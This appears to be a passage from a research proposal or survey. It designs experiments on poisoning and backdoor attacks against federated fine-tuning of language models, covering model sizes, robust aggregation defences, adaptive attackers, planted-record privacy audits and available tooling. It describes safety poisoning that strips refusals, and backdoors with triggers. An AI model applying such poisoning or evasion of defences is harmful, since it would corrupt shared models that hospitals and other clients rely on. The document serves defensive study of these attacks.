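| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Model size | About 10 million, 130 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters |
| Training | Rank-8 adapter, higher-rank adapter, all parameters |
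| Clients' data | Similar, moderately different, very different |
| Attack | None, safety poisoning, backdoor, ruining the model |
| Defence | Plain averaging, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, FLAME, one newer filter |
| Repeats | Three random starts |

The four models should have the same architecture, training text and safety training. If the safety training differs, the larger models may lose more refusals only because they started with more. Researchers would set the learning rate separately for each size using only honest clients, so that they don't mistake a badly trained model for a vulnerable one.

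One comparison in this design is especially useful. Rank-256 adapters on two matrices in each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model contain about 134 million numbers, roughly as many as the whole of the 130-million-parameter model. The updates are then equally long, but one model is about 50 times as large as the other. If a defence works on the smaller model and fails on the larger, the length of the update isn't the reason. (The higher rank should be a fixed fraction of each model's width, since a rank of 256 would make no sense for the smallest one.)

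Researchers often draw each client's mix of categories from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. Chen and colleagues did this with five categories of text length, but two hospitals' notes may be equally long even when their patients and tasks differ. The same α may also spread updates further apart on one model than on another. Guarantees for robust aggregation depend on how far honest updates lie from their average, relative to the length of that average, rather than on α. Experiments should therefore report this ratio as well as α.

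All ten clients would take part in every round, and two would be malicious. This satisfies Krum's condition of 2f + 2 < n, so having too many attackers couldn't explain a failure. The attackers would know the defence and get the same number of attempts to adapt to it at every model size. Against FedGraph, they could use random noise to make their updates differ, as described earlier.

A defence also has to be fair to honest clients. For each run, researchers should record how often the server rejects each honest client and how well the final model works for the client it serves worst. The proportion of flagged clients who are honest depends on how common attackers are. When 30% of clients were attackers, most of the Safe-FedLLM classifier's alarms were correct, even at the 7.5% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier. If only 1% of clients were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about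 88% of the clients it flagged would be honest.

### Testing privacy with planted records

The same training runs could test privacy. Researchers would write a set of fake clinical notes, toss a coin to decide whether each note goes into a client's data, and ask an attacker who sees the updates to guess which notes were included. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of included notes that the attacker correctly guesses were included, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of excluded notes that the attacker wrongly guesses were included.

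If training really satisfies differential privacy for single records, its definition limits how far apart these rates can be:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Suppose that 1,000 notes were included and 1,000 were not, and that the attacker correctly identifies 300 of the included notes and wrongly identifies 10 of the others as included. If we ignore the tiny δ, ε must be at least ln(0.30 / 0.01), or about 3.4. With the unfavourable end of the 95% range for each rate, the lower bound is still about 2.7. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, there would be a mistake in the code or the proof.

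An unsuccessful attack proves much less, since a better attacker might succeed. But the test works even for defences without any guarantee, such as compression or low-rank adapters, and it gives a number researchers can compare across model sizes. Some of the excluded notes should be near copies of included ones that differ only in a diagnosis or a date, because that is the distinction that matters to a patient.

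Planted notes must make up a small share of the data, or they will change the training they are meant to measure. Notes in the same run can also affect one another, so the simple ranges above are somewhat too narrow. Testing a guarantee for a whole client is much harder, because each run can include or leave out a given client only once. Researchers would need hundreds of runs, which would probably be practical only on the smaller models.

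### Counting the runs

The full design requires

4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 2,160 training runs.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 17 defences covered almost as many settings, 2,040, but used small image networks. An ordinary run on Llama3.1-8B with three clients per round took Tao and colleagues 2 hours 35 minutes. At that speed, 2,160 runs would take about 5,600 hours, or 233 days, on a single graphics card. Ten clients per round would more than triple the training time. The smaller models would be faster, but full fine-tuning of the largest would be slower and need more hardware.

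A smaller version keeps only the extremes, with two model sizes, two kinds of training and two levels of difference between clients. This reduces the number of runs to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 480. It is better than varying one thing at a time around a standard setting, because it can still detect a defence that fails only when the model is large and the clients also differ.

The smaller design gives a less precise estimate of how much a defence weakens with model size, measured as the drop in backdoor success it achieves on the small model minus the drop it achieves on the large one. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points throughout, the full design estimates this difference to within about 7.5 points and the smaller one to within about 11. These margins are narrower than for three isolated runs because each average covers many settings. Researchers could then add the middle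 sizes only for defences that seem to get worse with size, and run additional repeats for backdoors, whose results vary most.

A server that saves the updates from one run can also replay them through all five defences and record which clients each would have rejected, without any new training. This can screen out poor filters, but it can't replace the real runs, because a defence changes the shared model and therefore the updates clients send in the next round.

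### What existing tools supply

ByzFL, the library from González and colleagues, already provides much of what is needed to test defences against poisoning. Besides aggregation rules, it includes methods that make honest updates more alike before aggregation and settings for how much clients' data differ. Its adaptive versions of Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation try a range of attack strengths in each round and pick the one that moves the combined update furthest from the honest average. That suits attackers who want to ruin a model, but a backdoor may need only a small change in the right direction.

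The library also reports a worst-case score. For each attack, it takes the best test accuracy the model reached at any point in training, and the score is the lowest of these values. Focusing on the worst attack is sensible, but using the best accuracy from any point in training overstates how well the defence works. A model that reaches 80% in round 10 and collapses to 10% by round 50 would be credited with 80%. Testing the final model, or one picked using separate validation data, would give a more accurate figure.

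González and colleagues demonstrate ByzFL on handwritten digits and describe no backdoor or privacy tests. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes backdoors, but its models are also small image classifiers.

For language models, Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both built on OpenFedLLM, a framework for federated fine-tuning. An overlapping group of researchers built FedLLM-Bench to provide realistic test conditions. Ye and colleagues say neither project examined safety, so they added the attacks and defences themselves. Chen and colleagues took their five backdoors, and the practice of scoring with and without the trigger, from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for language models outside federated learning.

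These pieces should be fairly easy to combine. ByzFL's rules and attacks work on plain lists of numbers and don't depend on its training code, so a server could flatten each adapter, apply a rule and restore the original shape. Writing adaptive backdoor attacks for each defence and adding the planted-record test would take more work.
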